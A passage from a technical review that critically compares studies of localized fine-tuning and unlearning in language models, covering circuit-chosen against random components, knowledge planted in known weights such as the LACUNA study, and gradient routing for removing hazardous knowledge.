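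CLUE also differs from full-model training in its two-stage schedule. An ablation by Chen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of freezing. On the cybersecurity task, with sentiment as the skill to retain, they kept the first stage but trained every weight in the second. Forgetting barely changed, while accuracy fell by 26 points on the retained skill and by 5 on the other benchmarks. Freezing evidently helped, but they did not test a random set of the same size, so the logical analysis might have contributed little.

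*Navigating by Old Maps*, which shares its first author with CLUE, includes a random control on the same biology questions but uses a simpler circuit method. Chen and colleagues report a forgetting score (one minus accuracy) of 0.685 for the full model, 0.716 for random components and 0.736 for the circuit's components. Accuracy on the retained task was 46.7%, 44.1% and 45.7% respectively. The circuit's components beat random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention, a small advantage if it holds up. The full model forgot less and retained more, so it sits at a different point on the trade-off between the two.

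### Why the trials disagree

The findings of Guo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues found that output tracing often did no better than training all components, and Lee and colleagues found that three rankings did no better than random choice. None of those rankings is designed to find the stage at which the model retrieves a fact. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about fact lookup, which Lee and colleagues did not test. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) draws a related distinction between components that help produce an answer and places where its content can be edited. To choose which MLPs to train, it supplements causal tracing with tests that transplant weights between models.

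The size of the units also affects how hard random choice is to beat. LLaMA3.1-8B has 14,336 value vectors in each of its 32 layers, so a random tenth contains about 1,400 from every layer, including the layers where lookup happens. A random set of whole matrices, however, can miss most of those layers. Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the methods, because WAGLE normally scores individual weights and MemFlex scores LoRA modules.

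Restricting the search to value vectors may have excluded useful sites. *AI Engram* (2026) used a different technique to unlearn TOFU facts and compared the effects of changing different types of matrix. Changing only the query, key and gate matrices worked as well as changing all types. (A gate matrix controls how strongly each MLP neuron contributes.) Changing all the other types instead preserved general ability but failed to remove the facts. However, Lee and colleagues achieved forgetting by training value vectors, so this pattern may be specific to *AI Engram*'s technique.

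The two studies also measured success differently. Lee and colleagues tested whether a model could complete the original answers, and on that kind of test Guo and colleagues also found little difference between their fine-tuned models. Fact lookup stood out in Guo and colleagues' study when the question format changed, but Lee and colleagues did not use multiple-choice questions or retraining. Guo and colleagues plotted trade-off curves only for the experiment that set weights to zero, where fact lookup best preserved other CounterFact facts as forgetting increased. They plotted none for fine-tuning, the method Lee and colleagues used, so neither study rules out the other's result.

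The studies also used different training losses. Guo and colleagues and the CLUE study included a retain loss, which trains the model on material it should keep and can repair damage as it occurs. Lee and colleagues left it out because developers may not have access to such material, and because they saw it favour retention at the expense of forgetting. Without a retain loss, the choice of components should matter more for side effects, which makes Lee and colleagues' null result more surprising.

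How much damage unlearning does also depends on the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia with different degrees of separation between biology and other subjects, then applied three unlearning methods to each. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retain set as the least separated one at the same level of forgetting. With the third, they lost about three quarters as much, a difference within the error margins. The training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too. But if the facts in one trial share more structure with the retain set than the facts in another, the same localization method could look good in one trial and useless in the other.

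Finally, the most successful selection in these trials required hand analysis. Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers from probe curves, set the threshold for path patching themselves, and left out attention heads even though some heads after layer 2 affected the probes. These choices followed earlier research, but they make the method harder to apply to facts that nobody has studied. The method may also have succeeded simply because it selected early MLPs. The sports layers were nearly the same in all three models, so a fixed rule to train the MLPs in layers 2 to 8 would have selected almost the same components without any probes. The random-MLP control drew from all layers, so it could not test that rule. A control restricted to early MLPs would show whether the analysis works better than simply choosing early layers, which Hase and colleagues had already found to be good places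 to edit.

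## Trials on skills: chosen components against random ones

The trials on facts mostly changed MLPs, where models seem to do much of their recall. Developers more often use fine-tuning to teach a skill, such as arithmetic or evaluating a logical expression, and skills rely more on attention heads. Two studies with overlapping authors compared chosen and random components on such tasks. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, components chosen from the model's circuit before training did no better than random ones. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, published three months later, weights chosen by predicting what the circuit would be after training did much better.

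### How circuits change during training

Chen and colleagues first tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during full-model training. Each run trained the model on a target task and a second task it should retain, usually OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. Each run made ten passes through the data, and the researchers searched for the target task's circuit again at 20 points in each pass.

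Their measure of movement, circuit distance, is the sum of the absolute changes in the causal effects of all connections. In an invented example, if one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, before a normalization that makes tasks comparable. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between the effects found on two random samples, each a fifth of the data. A value near 1 means that both samples rank the connections in nearly the same order. Circuit conflict applies CLUE's logical formulas to the target task and the retained task, and counts the conditions that cannot all hold at once. A high count suggests that the two tasks require incompatible behavior from the same components.

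The table gives results for Mistral-7B on two skills and two sets of facts, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley".

| Task | Share of attention components in the circuit | Share of MLP components in the circuit | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 75% | 6% | 1.65 | 0.84 |
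| Reversing a list | 64% | 9% | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (facts) | 34% | 41% | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 37% | 56% | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Attention changed two to three times as much as the MLPs on every task, and both changed more on the skills. The gap between attention and MLPs may be partly an artefact of the published formula, which sums over connections. Attention has far more connections because the study counts each head's matrices separately, which gives Mistral-7B thousands of attention matrices but only 64 MLP matrices.

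Circuits changed even when the model had little left to learn. Mistral-7B already answered the pronoun questions perfectly, yet the attention distance for them was 0.80, about half the 1.67 for arithmetic. Increasing the training set from 500 to 100,000 examples barely affected the distance, but increasing the number of retained tasks from zero to ten raised it from 1.43 to 1.85.

Other researchers have also seen circuits change. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found new attention heads in the circuits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after both supervised and reinforcement learning on mathematics. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), ordinary LoRA training roughly halved the size of the circuits. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the activation direction for refusal changed after post-training, while the direction for truthfulness stayed similar.

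Part of the measured movement is probably noise. On arithmetic, the stability of the attention circuit was only 0.45, so two samples of the same data ranked the connections differently in the same model. Chen and colleagues interpret low stability as a sign that the model is still learning the task. But *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that circuits change when the prompt is rephrased or a new batch is drawn from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues do not report the distance between two circuits found on different samples in a model that has had no further training, which would be a useful baseline.

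### 800 chosen components against 800 random ones

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic, Boolean logic, pronoun gender, sentiment and Winogrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to. In one run, they trained every weight. In a second, they trained only the 800 components in the circuit found before training, about a fifth of the total. In the third, they trained 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices.

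On arithmetic, training only the chosen components and training only random ones both beat full training on the target task and the retained task, with less circuit conflict. The chosen components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Restricted training also beat full training on the other four tasks. The improvement seems to have come from limiting the update rather than from using interpretability to choose the components.

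Because the ratio is matched, the two restricted runs train about the same number of weights. The experiment therefore tests whether circuit analysis picks the right heads and layers, but not whether it finds a good balance between attention and MLPs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the tie to identifying the circuit before training, which leaves out components that the model will need later. The localized run then freezes those components. In support, they point out that circuits changed more in the restricted runs than in full training, as if the model had to work around the frozen parts. They suggest that restriction helps simply because having fewer trainable weights makes optimization easier.

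The tie has other possible explanations. If circuit discovery is noisy, the selection may have been poor even for the model before fine-tuning. A task may also have no single right circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that several structurally distinct circuits can each reproduce the same behaviour. Components outside a circuit also affect performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing a handful of random components from the small model OLMo-2-1B substantially reduced its accuracy.

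If the problem is that the map is out of date, selecting more components should help, because the selection will include more of those that become important later. Chen and colleagues tried selections of 500 to 4,000 components and report that the chosen ones began to do better than random ones at about 3,000 to 3,500. That is nearly 80% of the components, which they concede is close to training the full model. The advantage was also tiny, with arithmetic accuracy across all sizes at 71% to 76% for chosen components and 72% to 75% for random ones. The method of circuit discovery made a bigger difference. On the pronoun task, accuracy was 84%, 88% or 91%, depending on which of three methods was used to pick the components.

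The test of collateral damage was even weaker. Accuracy on OpenBookQA stayed between 24% and 27% in all these arithmetic runs, whether the components were chosen or random. Guessing would score 25%, so the test could not show whether either selection protected this skill. The study also gives conflicting results for the target task. Its main text states that arithmetic accuracy never rose above its level before training, but an appendix reports a gain of 32.6 points from full training.

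### Removing knowledge and removing a skill

These results conflict with those from unlearning, where localization has worked better, including in CLUE. Chen and colleagues propose that this is because unlearning studies mostly target knowledge, which depends on MLPs. If MLP circuits hardly move during training, a map made beforehand stays accurate. To test this, they compared the biology unlearning runs described earlier with runs that made Mistral-7B forget induction. The table shows forgetting, again measured as one minus accuracy, and how far the circuits moved in both sets of runs.

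| Removed | Components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology | Chosen | 0.736 | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | Chosen | 0.955 | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 |

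The chosen components led the random ones in forgetting by 2.0 points on biology but only 0.3 on induction, as the explanation predicts. However, the random components removed 95% of the induction skill, which left little room for a lead. Attention also moved less on biology than on induction, so the table cannot show whether the difference comes from stable MLPs or from a circuit that is more stable throughout. The comparison also covers only one task of each kind.

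A two-point lead is also hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues trained on induction without a retained task, accuracy with random components jumped from 33% to 81% between one pass and the next. It finished at 92%, compared with 89% for chosen components and 88% for full training. They report that results varied little across five random seeds, but the result at a given seed can still depend heavily on when training stops.

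### A separate trial, and one based on gradients

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), an entirely different group of authors, ran a similar comparison in *CircuitKIT*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. In one set of runs they updated the 30% of components that a circuit method ranked highest, in another a random 30%, and in a third the whole model.

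The best circuit method beat its random control by 3.0 points, or nine of the 300 test questions, and another scored 0.4 points below its control. Chance could easily produce such gaps with so few questions. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, the chosen components scored an average of 0.1 points below the random ones.

Training only part of the model had smaller side effects than training all of it. The original model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.05. It rose to 12.0–14.1 with the circuit selections, 11.7–13.9 with random ones, and 14.2–22.0 with full training. Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing 70% of the model protected its general language ability and that the choice of the other 30% did not matter. However, they used one seed and the same learning rate for every run, and full training on so few examples was unstable in a second model, so a gentler full-model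 run might have done less damage.

*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It ranks attention heads by gradient size before reinforcement learning on mathematics, instruction-following or coding. In three models of up to seven billion parameters, training the top-ranked half of the heads always beat training the bottom half, generally beat training a random half, and often matched or beat training the whole model.

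Gradients may have worked better as a guide because they show which heads training is about to change most, whereas a circuit shows what each head contributes now. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they trained the full model on arithmetic, located its circuit afterwards, and then restarted training with only those components. This worked better than both static localization and random choice. Like the restarted runs of Mukherjee and colleagues, however, the method needs a finished full-model run to choose the components.

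### Predicting the circuit that training will produce

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues try to estimate that later circuit without the full training run. They first train a copy of the model for one pass on a random 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. The difference between the copy's weights and the original weights $\theta$ is a small step $\Delta\theta$, which shows the direction in which training pushes the model.

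They then assume that training continues in this direction for $K$ times the distance. Let $E(a)$ be the attribution patching score of a weight or component $a$, and let $S$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the model's weights. $S$ therefore measures how the importance of $a$ changes as the model changes. The predicted score is

$$E_{\text{after}}(a) \approx E_{\text{now}}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

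This is the trapezoidal rule. It averages the score's rate of change at the two ends of the path and multiplies by the distance, instead of following the score along the whole path.

In an example with invented numbers, component A has a score of 0.30, component B has a score of 0.02, and $K$ is 40. A's score would change by 0.002 per probe-sized step at the start of the path and by −0.004 at the end, an average of −0.001, so its predicted score is 0.30 − 40 × 0.001 = 0.26. B's score would change by 0.01 per step at the start and 0.03 at the end, an average of 0.02, so its predicted score is 0.02 + 40 × 0.02 = 0.82. Static localization would rank A above B, but the prediction reverses that order.

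The formula assumes that training moves the weights in a straight line, but the direction changes as the gradient changes. The formula is also subject to the errors of attribution patching. A probe run on 1% of the data predicted the later circuit better than runs on 10% or 20%, though predictions became erratic with only one or two examples.

Choosing $K$ is a more practical difficulty. Chen and colleagues average the predictions over ten random values of $K$, drawn from a range that depends on the task. They found that 10 to 80 worked well for tasks the model could not do at first, and 0 to 10 for tasks it could mostly do. But they got these ranges by comparing predictions with the circuit of a fully trained model, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. They also trained a small network on the same comparisons to choose $K$ automatically. A developer with a new task could use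 the published ranges, but would have to trust that they work for that task.

Chen and colleagues use the predicted scores in two ways. The "neuron-level" version, despite its name, ranks individual weights. It trains the top 20%, about 1.4 billion of Mistral-7B's seven billion, and freezes the rest. The component-level version puts a LoRA adapter on every matrix and gives matrices with higher scores higher ranks, and therefore more trainable parameters. The ranks run from 1 to 32 and average 8.

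### Accuracy on arithmetic and logic

The neuron-level trial includes full training, a random control and three ways of choosing the weights. Static selection uses scores from the original model, and probe selection uses scores taken after the small probe run.

| Weights trained | Arithmetic accuracy | Logic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.66% | 69.27% |
| Random | 43.77% | 88.31% |
| Static | 55.83% | 87.49% |
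| Probe | 87.16% | 92.76% |
| Predicted | 98.79% | 98.51% |

Static localization beat random choice by 12 points on arithmetic but lost by 0.8 points on logic. The arithmetic result differs from the tie in *Navigating by Old Maps*, possibly because the trials were designed differently. The earlier trial selected whole matrices, included a retained task and asked for the answer itself, while the later one selected single weights, trained on one task and used multiple-choice questions.

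The predicted selection beat the random one by 55 points on arithmetic and 10 on logic. Much of the arithmetic gain came from the probe run alone, a simpler method that trains the model a little and then identifies which weights matter. The extrapolation added another 11.6 points. Chen and colleagues also made the sums harder, with up to seven digits or six steps, and report that accuracy fell steeply with the static and probe selections but held up well with the predicted one.

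In the LoRA version, arithmetic accuracy was 76.41% with randomly assigned ranks, 83.52% with static ones, 99.60% after the probe run and 100% with predicted ones. Extrapolating from the probe run therefore added only 0.4 percentage points on this task. Every selection scored above 99.6% on logic, so that test does not show which is better.

### How far the predicted selection's lead can be trusted

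The full-training baseline looks like a failed training run. It scored 15.66% on arithmetic questions with seven options, where guessing would score 14.3%. Some of the wrong options are strings such as "dnfidlg", which even a weak model should be able to rule out. Perhaps the run failed because all the methods used the same learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and three passes. Beating a baseline this weak is poor evidence that restriction helps. The low score is also hard to reconcile with how Chen and colleagues chose $K$, since they justify using a fully trained model as the reference partly because it performs the task well.

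Chen and colleagues define the label "Full-Param" once, as standard fine-tuning of all the parameters without localization, but they report its arithmetic accuracy as 15.66% in the neuron-level comparison and 71.83% in the component-level one. If both comparisons trained every weight, they should share the same run. The higher figure probably comes from training LoRA adapters of equal rank on every matrix, in which case only the lower figure describes a full-model update.

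The comparison with random weights does not depend on that baseline, and a 55-point lead is too large to dismiss as noise. But that lead measures only how well the model learned the new task. Chen and colleagues do not report how the random run affected the model's other abilities. They do report general accuracy when comparing their method with published ones. After arithmetic training, it was 60.1% for the neuron-level version of their method, 53.2% for CLUE and 59.7% for CircuitLoRA, which places adapters by circuit analysis. Without general accuracy for the random run, readers cannot tell how much choosing the right weights helped preserve it.

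It is also unclear whether the method works by predicting circuits. On four tasks, Chen and colleagues compared each ranking's top 50 units with the top 50 in a fully trained model. The static ranking matched 9 to 13 of them and the predicted ranking 14 to 18, so the prediction still missed about two thirds. They also found that the extrapolated term was at least ten times as large as the current score, even for the top-ranked components. The ranking thus mostly reflects how fast training changes a component's importance, so it may be closer to gradient-based selection than to circuit analysis. Gradients alone may not be enough, since WAGLE, which relies on them, reached only 66.4% on arithmetic. But WAGLE was designed for unlearning, so a ranking by plain gradient size would be a fairer comparison.

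The probe selection's 87.16% on arithmetic may also be a copying error, because the same figure appears in another table as the score of Guo and colleagues' fact-lookup method.

Three of the researchers worked on both studies and on CLUE. Work by Seth and colleagues independently supports the finding that static circuits do no better than randomly chosen components, but the evidence for predicted localization comes from its developers. They tested it on tasks with one-token answers because attribution scores measure the effect on a single next token. Most fine-tuning teaches a model to write whole responses, and a weight that matters for the first word may not matter for the rest. Chen and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using their method for ordinary instruction training.

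## Experiments on models whose storage location is known

In the trials covered so far, nobody knew where the model had stored the relevant knowledge or skill. A poor result could mean that the researchers had picked the wrong components, or that the choice of components hardly matters. To tell these explanations apart, several groups have put new knowledge into weights they chose in advance.

### Breaking the circle

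When the storage location is unknown, researchers can only check one localization method against another. Boglioni and colleagues call this circular, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) nearly has this problem. It uses one method to find "concept vectors", weight vectors that encode particular concepts, and then measures how much unlearning changes them. Existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Deleting the vectors removed the knowledge, so the model evidently needed them, but this doesn't rule out that it also stores the knowledge elsewhere.

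A researcher can plant invented facts in a known location by freezing every weight outside a chosen set while the model learns them. Only the chosen weights change, so whatever the model learned must be in those changes, and the researcher doesn't need a localization method to find it.

### The true location against a random one

Lee and colleagues tested whether poor localization explained why random value vectors (the outgoing weights of single MLP neurons) had worked better than ones chosen by localization methods. They first trained all the weights of their two models on the TOFU questions to be retained. They then planted the forget set in a known location by training only a random 10% of the value vectors on it. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

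Four unlearning losses, two models and two measures of success gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five seeds. The true location did better in nine and the random one in seven. No difference was close to statistical significance (the smallest p-value was 0.31).

These losses depend mostly on the model's final output, so they might not make use of a correct location. Lee and colleagues therefore trained more directly, matching each layer's MLP output to that of the model before it learned the forget set. The random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as the true ones.

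A likely reason is that a change in one place can cancel a change in another. If the planted weights add 1.0 to some output, an update elsewhere in the layer can add −1.0. The model then behaves as if the planted change were gone, although it is still there. Later training might disturb the cancellation and bring the knowledge back, but Lee and colleagues did not test for this.

### LACUNA: 1,200 invented people

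In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues planted personal details of 1,200 invented people in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights, which are all the weights except the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Ordinary text, which made up more than half of the training data, could change every weight.

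Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. Each group was assigned 5% of the maskable weights, so the knowledge to remove was in 15% of them. With 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorized enough of the details, and even with 5% both memorized less than with unrestricted training.

To measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the planted weights, Boglioni and colleagues rank all the weights by how much the method changed them. They compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random planted weight ranks above a random non-planted one. Suppose two planted weights change by 0.9 and 0.3, and two non-planted weights by 0.5 and 0.1. The planted weight changed more in three of the four pairs of a planted and a non-planted weight, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores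 0.5 on average. They also try other rankings, such as by how far the change reversed the planting, and report each method's best result.

The experiments compared AlphaEdit, MemFlex, SimNPO and an oracle. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update. SimNPO makes the unwanted answers less likely without restricting the update to chosen weights. The oracle, OracleGrad, is given the location of the planted information and trains only the weights there, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses, with the 1B model first and the 7B model second.

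| Method | AUROC | Forget set: answer tokens still correct | Retain set: answer tokens still correct | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2% / 37.1% | 58.8% / 69.2% | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 100% | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7% / 9.8% | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6% / 1.6% | 100% / 100% | −1.2 / −1.5 |

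OracleGrad's high AUROC is expected, since it could not change any other weights. Its results on erasure and retention together are more informative. MemFlex appears to match it in the 7B model, but MemFlex reduced the probability of the retained answers almost to zero, while OracleGrad kept it at 99.9%. OracleGrad did not always erase the most. For phone numbers in the 1B model, it left 6.3% of the answer tokens correct, compared with 1.5% for MemFlex and 1.7% for SimNPO.

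Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the erased details by fine-tuning each model on other people's details, which it had memorized but which were in neither set. They counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though it had barely targeted the planted weights. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

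### What the oracle's lead can and cannot prove

No run used OracleGrad's loss to train a random set of weights of the same size, so its success could come from the loss, from restricting which weights were trained, or from choosing the correct location. OracleGrad's weights also did not overlap with those assigned to the retained profiles, so it may have preserved those profiles by not training their weights. The retention test was fairly easy, because the retained questions always asked for a different kind of detail from the forgotten ones.

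The other methods' near-chance AUROC scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear, because the planted weights are scattered at random. Every matrix contains about the same share of these weights, so a method that chooses whole matrices cannot score much above 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edited and found no improvement, but neither method is designed to select individual weights. In early trials, the models memorized about as much when the researchers planted the details in whole attention heads and MLP neurons instead. Running the unlearning methods on such models would test interpretability more fairly.

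### Storage and the best place to intervene

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether the best place to remove a fact is where the model stores it. They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either a LoRA adapter or the model's own weights (the "backbone"). A localization score distinguished adapter facts from backbone facts with an AUROC of 0.981. They then unlearned 36 facts through each route, with about six million trainable parameters each time, and scored each result as forgetting minus collateral damage.

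LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. The storage location matched the better route for only 17, a near-chance rate that follows almost automatically from LoRA's near-total win. An AUROC of 0.98148 is 318/324, which 18 facts stored in LoRA and 18 stored in the backbone could produce, since 18 × 18 = 324. If the facts were split this way and LoRA always won, the storage location would match the better route for all 18 LoRA facts and none of the backbone facts. One exception among the LoRA facts then gives exactly 17.

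So LoRA worked better even for facts stored in the backbone. This is clear evidence against choosing the route by location alone, but the comparison also changes the kind of update. A LoRA adapter can alter many more weights than it has trainable parameters, so the LoRA runs may have done better because they could change more of the model. The experiment lacks the comparison that Lee and colleagues made between a true and a false location under the same kind of update.

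### The Intervention Score

Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before unlearning and $u_0$ the direction of the unlearning update, so that a small step of size $\eta$ leads to $\theta_0 - \eta u_0$. For a group of weights $g$, the projection $P_g$ keeps that group's entries and sets the rest to zero. If only group $g$ may change, the loss $\ell_q$ on a set of test examples $q$ becomes approximately

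$$\ell_q(\theta_0 - \eta P_g u_0) \approx \ell_q(\theta_0) + \eta\, e_{g,q}, \qquad e_{g,q} = -\langle P_g \nabla \ell_q,\; P_g u_0 \rangle$$

The effect $e_{g,q}$ is therefore the predicted rise in loss per unit of step. Qian and colleagues calculate it for four sets of examples: material to forget ($F$), material to retain ($R$), other behaviour to protect ($P$) and neutral material ($N$). The score is

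$$s(g) = \frac{e_{g,F} - d_g}{\epsilon + |e_{g,N}|}, \qquad d_g = \max(0,\; e_{g,P},\; e_{g,R})$$

The first term in the numerator rewards forgetting. The second, $d_g$, is the larger of the two kinds of predicted damage, and the zero in it prevents a group from earning credit for a predicted improvement. The denominator marks down groups whose effect extends to neutral material, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Here is an example with invented effects, ignoring $\epsilon$:

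| Group | Forget | Retain | Protected | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.20 = 1.5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.05 | (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 7.0 |

A would rank first on forgetting alone, but B has the better score. One weakness of the score is that it is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect the overall size of the effects. If all of B's effects were 100 times smaller, B would still score 7, although training it would achieve very little.

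In the main experiments, each group is one value vector, and the method trains the highest-scoring vectors up to a fixed budget. It can swap up to 10% of them late in training. The swaps raised a score of about 102 by at most 0.165 on average. They could not lower the score, because the original selection is one of the options at the end and the method keeps whichever scores best.

### Results that change with the loss

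On a version of TOFU, the Intervention Score with late swaps beat ten other ways of choosing value vectors in 19 of 20 comparisons. But random choice trailed it by only 0.005 with the NPO unlearning loss and 0.007 with the SimNPO loss, while WAGLE trailed it by 0.136 and 0.298. Under both losses, seven of the nine other rankings did worse than random choice, which supports Lee and colleagues' earlier finding.

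On LACUNA's 7B model, most rankings beat random choice. With NPO, for example, random vectors averaged 5.11 and the best ranking 6.54. The planted weights are scattered so that every value vector has about the same share of them, so the rankings could not have worked by separating planted vectors from unplanted ones. They may instead have found vectors that were more active on the relevant prompts.

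The best ranking also depended on the loss. Projected Causal came first of ten methods with NPO but eighth with SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. In a further set of runs, the Intervention Score with swaps beat three selected competitors under each loss. With NPO, it beat Projected Causal by 0.43, but Projected Causal's average had fallen by 0.78 since the first set, so the win may not be stable.

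With OracleGrad's loss, the Intervention Score with swaps averaged 102.6, compared with 109.7 for Projected Causal. The whole gap came from birth cities, where all eight competing methods outscored the Intervention Score with swaps. Without birth cities, the two methods scored almost the same, and Projected Causal led by 0.86 when Qian and colleagues repeated the runs with new seeds.

### Fitting the results together

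The findings about location conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Lee et al. and Qian et al. scored models immediately after unlearning, when a change elsewhere in the network can hide the planted knowledge as well as a direct reversal can. Boglioni et al. also tested whether the knowledge came back, and targeting the correct location most plausibly helps on that test.

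Even in these models, the evidence is mixed. SimNPO matched the oracle's resistance on two of the four kinds of detail, so lasting removal does not always require targeting the planted weights. But in the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Applying OracleGrad's loss to random weights and then running the same resurfacing attack would show how much of this difference comes from location.

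### Deciding the location during training

Developers who control training can choose where a model stores knowledge instead of looking for it afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example, so that chosen data updates only chosen parts of the network. Deleting those parts should remove what the model learned from that data. LACUNA uses the same kind of masking to plant its profiles.

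Cloud and colleagues found that routing a few examples to one part of a model can also draw related knowledge there, an effect they call absorption. When they routed the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, that dimension also became associated with "Sacramento" and "Oregon". They propose that once some units specialize in a subject, those units help predict related text, which leaves less for other units to learn.

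In their first attempt at scale, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP dimensions in each of eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those dimensions raised the loss on ordinary text even more than on hazardous biology text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on the biology text and 0.032 above it on ordinary text.

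Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the model ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

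In a relearning test, this model needed 350 training steps to recover its biology knowledge, as many as a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model treated with RMU, a conventional unlearning method, needed 50. Using the localization method was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute. Absorption also made the method tolerant of missing labels. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as they would have from 965,000 in ordinary training.

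Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used separate removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, in models of up to five billion parameters. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. When every document had a label and only one subject was switched on, LoRA adapters worked about as well as the modules, provided that the frozen model underneath had never seen the subject. But switching on several adapters at once generally made the model worse, which did not happen with the modules. When half the labels were missing, the modules also removed subjects much more thoroughly than the adapters did.

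Newer work applies routing to pretrained models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes updates into adapters on frozen models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) trains chosen experts (MLPs that the model activates only for some tokens) to hold hazardous knowledge. It trains the rest to work without the chosen experts, so that the hazardous knowledge already in the rest fades.

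### Separation without localization

Wybitul and colleagues also trained models this way to study entanglement. They applied the method from *Beyond Data Filtering* to the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The more steps they applied it to, the further apart the model's final-layer activations for biology and other subjects became, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

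They did not delete the reserved weights or give the unlearning methods their location. The lower collateral damage in the more separated models therefore did not require localization during unlearning. With one method, the benefit extended to medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are close to biology but were not protected by the unlearning loss. The most entangled model lost about four times as much on these subjects as the more separated ones. With RMU, the differences were too small to rank the models.

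This fits the earlier argument from superposition that training even well-chosen weights disturbs whatever else those weights store. Roland and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for removable modules, since perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap heavily.

### How far planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

In ordinary pretraining, every weight can change, and a fact may end up spread across the network or stored near related facts. Planting forces the fact into a set of weights that the researchers chose at random. The experiments therefore cannot show how compactly models normally store knowledge, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that such knowledge may not be very localized.

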